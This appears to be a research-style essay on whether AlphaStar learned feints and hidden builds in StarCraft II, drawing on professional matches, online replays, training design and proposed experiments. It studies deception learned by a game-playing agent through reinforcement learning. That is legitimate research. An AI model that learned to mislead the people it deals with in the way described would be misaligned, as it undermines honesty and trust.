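MaNa's raids rank much higher on the ladder of evidence than anything AlphaStar did in December. His Warp Prism appeared where it could threaten something, and AlphaStar must have seen it, because its army turned back. Bringing the whole army home was the wrong response, since a few defenders would have been enough, and it gave MaNa the time he needed. The sequence repeated within a single game. There is also some evidence of sensitivity, because MaNa's raids depended on where AlphaStar's army was. He left when it came home and returned when it had gone, and his Observer helped him keep track of it.

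The raids still weren't a textbook feint. The Immortals would have done real damage if AlphaStar had ignored them, so its only mistake was how much of its army it sent in response. That makes the raids closer to a diversion, in the US Army manual's sense. MaNa may have started out wanting to kill workers and then noticed that AlphaStar's army came home every time. If the replay shows that he often left while there was still something worth killing and no defender in range, he probably cared more about drawing the army back than about the damage.

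It is also unclear how much the raids affected the result. They stopped an attack that might have ended the game, but AlphaStar was making other mistakes. MaNa said afterwards that the agents were stubborn about sticking to basic units, and that in this game this approach "did not work out".

### Why did AlphaStar keep turning back?

Korzekwa considered three explanations for the loss: the agent couldn't cope with the camera, it had trained too little, or AlphaStar had always had easily exploitable flaws and MaNa found one in his sixth game. He suspected that the first two mattered most but found the third hard to dismiss. Silver said he couldn't tell whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training or the different opponents.

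TLO's experience supports the third explanation. The agents he played in December didn't have to manage a camera, and he too saw them pull back much of their army to deal with a small raid. So the camera probably didn't cause the problem, though it may have made it worse.

The fog of war may have played a part. Whenever the Warp Prism flew out of sight, AlphaStar could keep track of it only through its network's memory. If that memory failed, AlphaStar would have responded to every raid as if it were the first. But AlphaStar might also have remembered the Prism and still turned back each time because it had never learned a better response.

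Young compared AlphaStar to a bot in the 1999 shooter *Unreal Tournament* that kept charging into his rockets because it couldn't learn from its mistakes. The comparison is only partly right. AlphaStar's weights were fixed during a game, and Vinyals named adapting to new opponents as a goal for later research, but an agent with a memory can change its behaviour without changing its weights. Training could, in principle, have taught AlphaStar to leave some defenders behind after a second raid.

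In the discussion below Team Liquid's report, one player argued that AlphaStar had responded to the Warp Prism "perfectly consistently, which was exactly the problem". Another asked why it would have learned anything else when attacking hard with a good economy had kept working against other versions of itself (*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*). On this view, the response was a habit that had worked well enough in training, and MaNa was the first opponent to exploit it.

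### What players found in the online games

AlphaStar's 360 games on Battle.net provide much more evidence. It played them anonymously, so most opponents could not prepare for it or deliberately try out tricks on it.

Some players worked out afterwards that they had faced AlphaStar. Korzekwa describes a game against Lowko, a Dutch streamer who played in the league just below Grandmaster. Lowko's opponent played Terran, a race that can lift its buildings off the ground. When it had clearly lost, it lifted its buildings and flew workers into his base to fight. The replay also showed that it never used control groups, the hotkeys with which people select sets of units. Other players then posted dozens of replays of opponents that didn't use them either.

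In these games, the suspected AlphaStar sometimes trapped itself in its own base with its buildings, or stuck to a failing strategy. It also crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a cleverly placed enemy unit, which worked as bait whether or not its opponent intended it. Korzekwa mentions no feints, hidden builds or proxy buildings by AlphaStar in these games, though he wasn't looking for them in particular. He wrote in September 2019, before DeepMind confirmed which games were AlphaStar's.

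After DeepMind published the replays, a viewer of the longest Terran–Zerg game wrote that AlphaStar had walked into predictable traps several times, for example by chasing small groups of Zerglings, the cheapest Zerg soldiers. The viewer thought a human would have noticed the traps after the first one.

Another viewer, who had gone through many of the replays, wrote that a strong human whose army is being countered might fake the next attack while secretly switching to aircraft. He had not seen AlphaStar do anything like that. This is one of the few direct statements about feints by someone who had studied the online games, but he was discussing changes of strategy and could have overlooked a feint with a handful of units.

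His explanation was also doubtful. He thought AlphaStar was a collection of agents that could each play only one style, so it couldn't switch styles in the middle of a game. That roughly describes the December series. But online, a single main agent played all of AlphaStar Final's games with each race, and Vinyals and colleagues write that it was free to choose its own strategy.

The same viewer noticed that AlphaStar often destroyed a small obstacle outside its base. He said people do this to avoid clicking on it by accident in a battle, but AlphaStar never misclicked. He concluded that it had copied the habit from human replays and kept it because it did no harm. If he is right, it could have copied the movements of a feint in the same way.

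### Scouting and a Dark Shrine

Players' first impression was that AlphaStar neither hid its own buildings nor looked for its opponent's. Doing either would have meant it was at least acting as though hidden information mattered. It watched for approaching armies and moved to meet them, but it didn't seem to inspect the opponent's base and change its plans based on what it found.

Vinyals and TLO gave a more favourable picture of AlphaStar's scouting in late 2019 on the *Pylon Show*, a StarCraft talk show. According to a viewer who had believed that AlphaStar never scouted buildings, they showed it checking specifically for a Lair, the building that gives Zerg players access to more advanced units. They said it also looked for several other types of building. It appeared to adjust its play to what it found. But they agreed that scouting was one of its weaker skills, and that this limited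 the strategies that depend on scouting.

The viewer also reported that they showed examples of AlphaStar trying and failing to hide a Dark Shrine. This is the most direct report of AlphaStar trying to hide a build, and the Dark Shrine is the building a Protoss player has most reason to conceal. The report also fits what Vinyals said in January about agents that cancelled buildings once a scout had seen them.

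This evidence is only a viewer's one-line summary of a broadcast, and it doesn't identify the games or explain why the placement looked like an attempt to hide. The attempts failed, so they can't show that AlphaStar ever benefited from a hidden build. They reach the first rung of the ladder, movement, but not the second, because the opponent saw the building.

Even so, this is better evidence than the surveys offer for feints. It comes secondhand from the head of the project and a professional player, and anyone with the replays can look for more cases. A systematic check would record where AlphaStar Final built its Dark Shrines in its 30 Protoss games and test whether it chose unusual places more often than human players do.

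### The games at BlizzCon

In November 2019, visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention, could play against AlphaStar. One of them was Joona "Serral" Sotala, a Zerg player and the 2018 world champion. AlphaStar won four of their five games.

The best account of the games against Serral is by a long-time viewer of professional StarCraft who had been sceptical of AlphaStar. AlphaStar played three of the games as Protoss and won them all through an excellent economy and precise control, including several simultaneous Disruptor attacks. It won even though it left gaps between its buildings that let Serral's units run in and kill workers. In one game it lost an entire army because it had built the wrong units.

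AlphaStar won its one game as Zerg with a polished early attack. The viewer thought that Serral saw the attack coming and could have stopped it by playing more safely, so this doesn't look like a hidden build. In the game it lost, as Terran, AlphaStar prepared for an early Zerg attack and then kept making the same units after Serral had switched to more powerful ones. The account describes no feint by either side.

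The result is impressive, but the conditions were poor for a serious match. Serral had no warm-up and didn't use his own equipment. Another commenter pointed to a streamer who played ten games against AlphaStar at the same event, also without preparation, and won seven. The commenter thought the streamer had largely figured AlphaStar out by the end. If so, a less accomplished player than Serral did better partly because he had more time to learn AlphaStar's habits.

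### Did AlphaStar understand why its moves worked?

After the *Nature* paper came out, the same sceptical viewer argued that AlphaStar did not really do the "strategy" part of a strategy game. A human player can think, "If I do this, my opponent could do that, so I'd better do something else." The viewer said AlphaStar never reasoned like this. In the league, an agent with a weak strategy lost to an agent that exploited it, and training then favoured agents without the weakness. The surviving agents behaved as though they had thought about the danger, but they could counter only strategies that the league had produced.

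The critic's best evidence was AlphaStar's building placement. In one online game, AlphaStar trapped its own units behind its factories. A Terran player can lift a factory out of the way, but AlphaStar destroyed one and began rebuilding it before the units could get out. Another player said AlphaStar had learned to put supply depots, which Terrans can raise and lower like gates, at the front of its base and to raise them during an attack. In the game that player described, however, it left a gap in the wall and raised the depots after the enemy had already run in.

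AlphaStar had apparently learned to build parts of a wall but not what a wall is for. A wall of depots helps only once the last gap is closed. Similarly, a threatening march wastes time unless another attack takes advantage of it. An agent that builds three-quarters of a wall might also start a feint and never follow it up.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with the critic's broader conclusion. He argued that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could produce in a large enough network. His example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, whose network plays at a professional level without searching through future moves and handles positions that were not in its training. He asked what would count as reasoning if that was only "if I see X, I do Y".

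Christiano also suspected that the factory blunder came from AlphaStar Supervised, which had no league training. Another commenter found the replay and showed that the player was AlphaStar Mid, which did have league training. Christiano accepted that he had overestimated the agent, but he kept his general argument because it was about what training can achieve, not what AlphaStar had achieved.

The critic also wrote that AlphaStar's Zerg agents relied on early attacks, so its Protoss and Terran agents had never practised against a good late-game Zerg and were weaker against human Zerg players than against others. AlphaStar Final's published results can test this prediction:

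| AlphaStar Final playing as | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

The weakness he described doesn't appear in these figures. As Protoss, AlphaStar had a slightly higher rating against Zerg players (6,297) than against Protoss players (6,196). As Terran, it won a larger share of its games against Zerg than against Protoss or Terran, although its rating against Zerg was slightly the lowest of the three because those opponents were weaker. The samples are small, and AlphaStar may have won before the late game began.

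Silver had described the design more modestly in January, saying that AlphaStar dealt with its opponent implicitly, by learning whatever behaviour worked best, and did not build "a model of what the opponent is actually seeing". He thought this was a more manageable way to handle hidden information than the explicit reasoning about hidden cards in the best poker programs. No part of AlphaStar was therefore designed to represent what MaNa knew. The network might have learned to do so anyway, but nobody has shown that it did.

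Young believed that StarCraft requires a "theory of mind", an understanding of what others know and want. He wrote that if a player scouts a base and finds no production buildings, the buildings must be somewhere else, and the fact that the opponent is hiding them is also a clue. In 2019 he thought neural networks were far from having this understanding. But a network could learn to search the map whenever a base looks too empty, without representing the opponent's intentions. It could find many hidden buildings this way, though it would probably fail against an unfamiliar trick.

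### Can an agent that falls for feints still make them?

AlphaStar's failure against the Warp Prism is good evidence that the prototype had no general understanding of its opponents. An agent that could infer why MaNa kept retreating as soon as its army arrived would probably have found a simple counter. The later versions fell for traps and bait in online games, which suggests that they had similar trouble, but this evidence is weaker because human players also fall for bait.

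AlphaStar could still have feinted, because making a feint and recognising one are different skills. An agent could learn that sending four Stalkers to one base makes an attack on another more likely to succeed, without understanding why. It could then feint well and still fail to recognise an opponent's feint.

MaNa's success suggests that small raids meant to draw armies home were probably rare in the league, or rarely worked there. DeepMind trained the prototype against the league's agents. If many of them had used such raids, an agent that fell for the trick every time would have lost often, and training would have pushed it to leave some defenders behind. This is only moderate evidence, since the prototype's week of training may have been too short to learn the defence, and, as Korzekwa notes, it is hard to know which tactics the agents met without seeing their training games. It is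 also not evidence about other kinds of feint, or about AlphaStar Final, which came from a different league.

The online results can't establish how well AlphaStar understood its opponents either. They came from blind games, in which opponents didn't know whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was in repeated play. The rating calculation also treats every result as independent of the others, which is reasonable for blind games but would not be if opponents learned from each game and passed on what worked.

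The same conditions would have made it hard for opponents to learn to recognize any feints that AlphaStar made. A bluff that works on someone who has never seen it may fail the third time, but few of AlphaStar's online opponents could have known that they were seeing it again. A long series between AlphaStar Final and one professional would have tested whether the human could find another trick like the one with the Warp Prism, and whether AlphaStar's threats still worked once the human had learned which ones to ignore.

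## How could training have produced feints and hidden builds?

AlphaStar could have copied feints and hidden builds from people. It could also have kept them because they beat opponents who couldn't see through the fog, or encountered them in the league when other agents used them against it. Park and colleagues say that AlphaStar learned to feint effectively, which means more than repeating the movements of a human feint only because they were in its training data.

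### Copying people

The 971,000 human replays almost certainly contain many feints and hidden builds. In *Oriol Vinyals*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview recorded after the December matches, Vinyals compared learning from the replays to machine translation. The input is a sequence of observations and actions, and the output is the next action.

A replay doesn't record why a player did something. If a human sends eight Stalkers towards a base, stops short and brings them home, the network learns that such a march is likely in similar positions. It can then reproduce the march without learning its purpose.

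Human play kept its influence after the imitation stage. Vinyals and colleagues penalised agents throughout league training whenever their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In simplified form, training tried to maximise

expected result − β × difference from human play,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Under this rule, a copied habit that does no harm tends to survive, because dropping it gains nothing and incurs a penalty. The habit of destroying small obstacles outside the base, which one viewer noticed in the online games, may have survived this way. So could a feint that achieved nothing, provided it cost little.

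The 2019 agents also received a statistic, *z*, that summarized a human strategy. It listed the first 20 buildings and units a player made, in order, along with the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. In league training, the main agents often got a *z* from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following it. One part of this reward depended on how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the human's, and another depended on the number of mismatches between the two lists of what appeared. Each part was active with 25% probability.

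If the sampled human had built a Dark Shrine, the agent could earn reward for building one, whether or not it helped to win. But *z* contains nothing about where armies went, so a reward based on it could never directly favor a feint. The paper's definition of *z* doesn't mention the location of buildings either, and if the reward ignored location, a Shrine in the main base earned as much as one in a remote corner.

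This can't explain the December series, because *z* was added only in the later version, according to *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a rival StarCraft II agent. AlphaStar also played online without a *z*, so nobody gave it a build order there.

AlphaStar's strength depended heavily on human data. In a smaller experiment on one map, an agent trained without any human data reached an Elo rating of 149, compared with 603 for the game's built-in Elite bot. Starting from the imitation network raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding *z* raised it to 1,540.

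David Choi of DeepMind, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, explains in a 2020 master's thesis why an agent that experiments at random will almost never discover some strategies. His example is the Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible. To use it well, a player has to scout the opponent's defences, put up several buildings, produce the Banshee, research its cloak, and then cloak and retreat at the right moments. Leaving out any step makes the plan worse than not trying it.

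A feint has the same problem, because the threat and the follow-up are useful only together. An agent would be much more likely to learn to feint if it had already picked up most of the sequence from human replays.

### What a reward for winning can teach

Once the agents played each other, training made actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. The reward was not discounted over time, so a building placed in the third minute could in principle earn as much credit as the attack that ended the game. The fog of war also limited what opponents could see, so hiding something could raise the chance of winning, even though the agents were not rewarded for secrecy itself.

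In this invented example, one player builds either a normal army or Dark Templar from a hidden Shrine. The opponent must decide whether to spend resources on detection before finding out which. The table gives the first player's chance of winning.

| | Opponent has no detection | Opponent has detection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal army | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hidden Dark Templar | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The normal army does slightly better against an opponent with detection, who has spent resources on something useless. Suppose the opponent buys detection in a share *q* of games. The first player then wins with probability

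- normal army: 0.5(1 − q) + 0.6q = 0.5 + 0.1q
- hidden Dark Templar: 0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.9 − 0.7q

These are equal when q = 0.5. Now suppose the first player hides Dark Templar in a share *h* of games. The first player's chance of winning is

- if the opponent has no detection: 0.5(1 − h) + 0.9h = 0.5 + 0.4h
- if the opponent has detection: 0.6(1 − h) + 0.2h = 0.6 − 0.4h

These are equal when h = 0.125, so the first player hides Dark Templar in one game in eight at equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own habits. The opponent buys detection in half of all games, and the first player wins 55%.

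If the opponent could see the choice first, they would buy detection only against Dark Templar. The first player would win 50% of games with a normal army and 20% with Dark Templar, so they would always choose the normal army. The fog therefore adds five percentage points to the first player's win rate. Most of that gain comes in games without Dark Templar, because the opponent still buys detection in half of them.

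A program could learn when to hide Dark Templar without representing what its opponent sees or believes. Suppose it only keeps a running average of how often each choice wins. If the opponent buys detection in 30% of games, hidden Dark Templar might win 69% of the time and a normal army 53%, so the program would hide more often. If the opponent reacts by buying detection in 80% of games, hidden Dark Templar might win 34% of the time and a normal army 58%, so the program would hide less often.

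This could still be deception under Park and colleagues' definition, because the program regularly leaves opponents with a false idea of what is coming, and training has favoured the behaviour for that reason. But it would be wrong to say that the program intends to mislead them.

Work on other games suggests that selection can produce more elaborate bluffs. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. In one game, DeepNash chased an enemy 8 with an unrevealed Scout, which ranks only 2, as though it were the powerful 10. The opponent brought up its Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout. This is a good example of a decoy, because the opponent responded to it and DeepNash benefited. But the paper presents it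 as an illustration and doesn't test whether DeepNash represented what its opponent believed.

*SCC* provides evidence from StarCraft II that league training can go beyond copying human play. The agent began by imitating human replays and then trained in a league like AlphaStar's. It beat two top professionals 2-0 each, and players who faced it reported that it used strategies rare in human games. Those strategies weren't necessarily deceptive, though.

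### Pressure from the league

In the 2019 league, the choice of opponents strongly favoured agents that could deal with tricks. A main agent, the kind that later played online, played 35% of its training games in self-play and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% were mostly against old main agents it could no longer beat and past exploiters that specialised in beating main agents.

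For the games against past members, the chance that agent A would face opponent B was

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. A larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Take p = 2 and only two candidates, one that A beats 90% of the time and one that it beats 40% of the time. Their weights are 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.6² = 0.36, so A plays about 97% of these games against the harder one.

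If that opponent relied on a hidden Dark Shrine, A would face hidden Shrines in nearly all of those games until it coped better. If opponents had been chosen evenly, A would have faced them in only half of its games, and in far fewer in a league with hundreds of members, so it could have largely ignored the problem.

Exploiters supplied the tricks. A main exploiter trained against the three main agents and joined the league as a fixed opponent once it had beaten all three in more than 70% of games, or when its time ran out. Its successor started again from the imitation network, so it began with human strategies, including any hidden builds the network had copied, and could develop whichever one the main agents currently handled badly.

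Exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 such cycles in the league that involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. This would be expected if exploiters relied on narrow strategies, such as staking everything on a hidden build. But a narrow strategy can also be a fast attack that the player makes no effort to hide.

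AlphaStar Final may therefore have learned from the league to survive hidden builds more than to use them. Online, people played against the main agents, not the exploiters. A main agent could still have learned to hide something occasionally, as in the invented example, but a trick that works only on unprepared opponents would lose its value as the league adapted. DeepMind's account of the early Dark Templar rushes in the December league fits this pattern, although that league gave agents individual training goals and did not have the exploiter system of 2019.

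Some deceptive strategies may have lasted until the December matches. In the podcast interview, Vinyals gave hiding buildings near the enemy base and hiding the technology for invisible units as examples of "cheese". He said two of the ten agents that played TLO and MaNa had used cheesy strategies. He also thought the league needed agents like these to prepare the others for such attacks.

This is stronger evidence for hidden builds than anything in DeepMind's publications, since it comes from the head of the project and concerns games against professionals. The forward buildings in MaNa's fifth game fit the description. But Vinyals didn't identify either game, and he also counted an attack with Photon Cannons and workers as cheese. He didn't say that TLO or MaNa missed the buildings.

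The case for feints is weaker. The agents tended to pull back too much of their army to deal with a small raid, which suggests that training in the December league had not produced even a simple and profitable diversion.

### A value function that could see both sides

During training, AlphaStar's value function, which estimated who would win, received the opponent's observations as well as AlphaStar's own. No player has that information during a game. In an experiment against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents whose value function received only the agent's own observations.

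The value function mattered because training compared each result with its prediction. Suppose an agent sends Dark Templar into a base and loses them because the opponent happens to have an Observer. Given only the agent's own view, the value function can't distinguish this attack from one that is about to succeed, so its estimates are poor and the training updates based on them are noisy. Adding the opponent's view makes it possible to separate bad decisions from bad luck more reliably.

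This didn't let AlphaStar see through the fog when it played. The policy, the part that chose actions, received only the agent's own observations and earlier actions, plus *z* when there was one. The value function wasn't needed after training. If two games had looked identical from AlphaStar's side, the policy would have given the same action probabilities in both, even if a Dark Shrine stood in the fog in only one of them. Training could teach the policy how often Shrines appear in such positions, but not whether there was one in a particular game.

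The ablation also doesn't show that AlphaStar modelled its opponents' beliefs. The value function was given the opponent's observations, so it didn't have to infer them. Observations also differ from the conclusions a player draws from them. MaNa, for example, saw the Gateways and expected an all-out attack. And the improvement could have come largely from knowing the size of the enemy army, which doesn't require modelling beliefs.

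The value function may nevertheless have made hiding easier to learn. When an enemy scout saw a Dark Shrine, the value function could have lowered its estimate of the agent's chances, which would have discouraged the actions that exposed the building. Because the training signal depended on what the opponent saw, the policy could then have learned to keep Shrines away from scouts even if it never represented the opponent's view.

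Like Silver, Vinyals described AlphaStar's handling of its opponent as implicit, and he said in the interview that it got no extra reward for predicting the enemy. Choi writes in a thesis that StarCraft strategies often rely on a "theory-of-mind expectation" of what the opponent will do, but this describes what the game demands and is not a finding about the network.

### Telling the sources apart

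A feint can be copied from human games, selected in training because it helps the agent win, or sensitive to what the opponent believes. These can overlap. For example, an agent might copy a march from a human game, then learn in the league when it helps. The table shows what each kind of feint would look like in an experiment.

| Kind of feint | Why the agent makes it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
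| Copied | People made similar movements in similar positions | An agent trained only by imitation makes it about as often |
| Selected | It led to more wins in the league | League training makes it more common where it helps, and it fades if it stops fooling opponents |
| Belief-sensitive | The agent estimates what the opponent knows | The agent changes its behaviour when only the opponent's knowledge would differ |

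The simplest test for copying is to put an imitation agent and a league agent in the same positions many times and count the feints. Researchers could also remove the penalty for departing from human play and continue training. Copied feints that lower the win rate even slightly should then gradually disappear, while those that help the agent win should remain.

To test for selection, researchers could let the training opponents see the whole map while the agent stays under the fog. In the invented example, hidden Dark Templar would drop from one game in eight to none. *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that researchers can change the fog during training. Its agent trained against itself with no fog and could then play under fog with the help of a scouting module. However, the researchers removed the fog for both sides, and they did so to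 simplify training rather than to study deception.

A better test for feints would be to retrain the agent at length against opponents trained to hold their position whatever threat appears. If the agent still sent empty threats at the same rate, those threats probably served some purpose other than drawing defenders away.

Sensitivity to an opponent's beliefs is the hardest to establish, because an agent can react to a cue without understanding it. If AlphaStar cancels a Dark Shrine whenever an enemy scout comes near, it may have learned only that Shrines tend to fail after scouts appear. Researchers could compare two scouts at the same distance from the Shrine, one with a clear view of it and one below a cliff that blocks its view. An agent that cancels in both cases is probably reacting only to how close the scout is.

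An agent that reacts only to the scout with a clear view might still have learned a more precise cue from many similar games. A stricter test would use a situation absent from training. For example, an agent could learn to use Xel'Naga towers, which give a wide view of the map, without ever meeting an opponent who held one. If it then avoided building within sight of an enemy tower, it would have applied what it had learned about its own vision to its opponent's. Researchers could also check whether the network's memory encodes what the opponent has seen, and whether altering that information changes the agent's decisions.

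### Has anyone run these tests?

DeepMind doesn't appear to have released the trained league agents. The *Nature* paper lists replays, match data, pseudocode and details of the architecture, but no trained weights. The AlphaStar software package DeepMind later published contains network designs and tools for learning from recorded games, but no code for training through live play. Its page lists no releases.

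Outsiders can examine what the agents did but can't put them in new situations. The online replays allow a rough comparison between AlphaStar Supervised, which learned only from human play, and AlphaStar Final, which also trained in the league. If feints were much more common in AlphaStar Final's games, that would suggest that league training favored them. But each agent played only 30 games per race, and AlphaStar Final faced stronger opponents, who might have given it more reason to feint.

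Researchers could build a larger imitation baseline with the code from *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023). The paper's agents learned from data on about 1.4 million human games, without any further play. The best of them beat DeepMind's earlier imitation agent 90% of the time. However, most of the paper's results come from agents without memory, which can't take account of a scout once it is out of sight.

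A program like *DefogGAN* (2020) might help researchers judge what an opponent could have guessed. It predicts hidden units from a partial view of the original StarCraft, so researchers would have to adapt it to StarCraft II. Its predictions would show what a player could reasonably have inferred, but not what MaNa or any other player actually believed.

Several teams have built open versions of the full system. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, released DI-star, which it says matched top professionals in several games after five weeks of training, so it is a promising substitute for AlphaStar in such tests. *TStarBot-X* (2020) is also open, but its developers found that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's methods didn't work with far less computing power. They added rules to guide the agent's choices, so a feint by TStarBot-X might come from those rules rather than training. *mini AlphaStar* is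 small enough to train on one ordinary server, which makes experiments easier to repeat, but its behavior is weaker evidence about play at Grandmaster level.

Generals.io may be the easiest game in which to test whether fog and a reward for winning are enough to produce feints. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* started from random weights and learned only from winning and losing against itself, with no human games and no league, so any feints it makes can't be copies of human ones. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189-67 and 32-18. Researchers could run the test by using the open code to retrain the agent with the fog removed for one side, though the result wouldn't show whether fog and that reward produced any feints in AlphaStar.

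No known published study has run these tests on AlphaStar's replays or on an open reimplementation. Published work on the reimplementations mostly measures how well the agents play and how efficiently they learn, and neither measure distinguishes a copied feint from one the agent learned to use.
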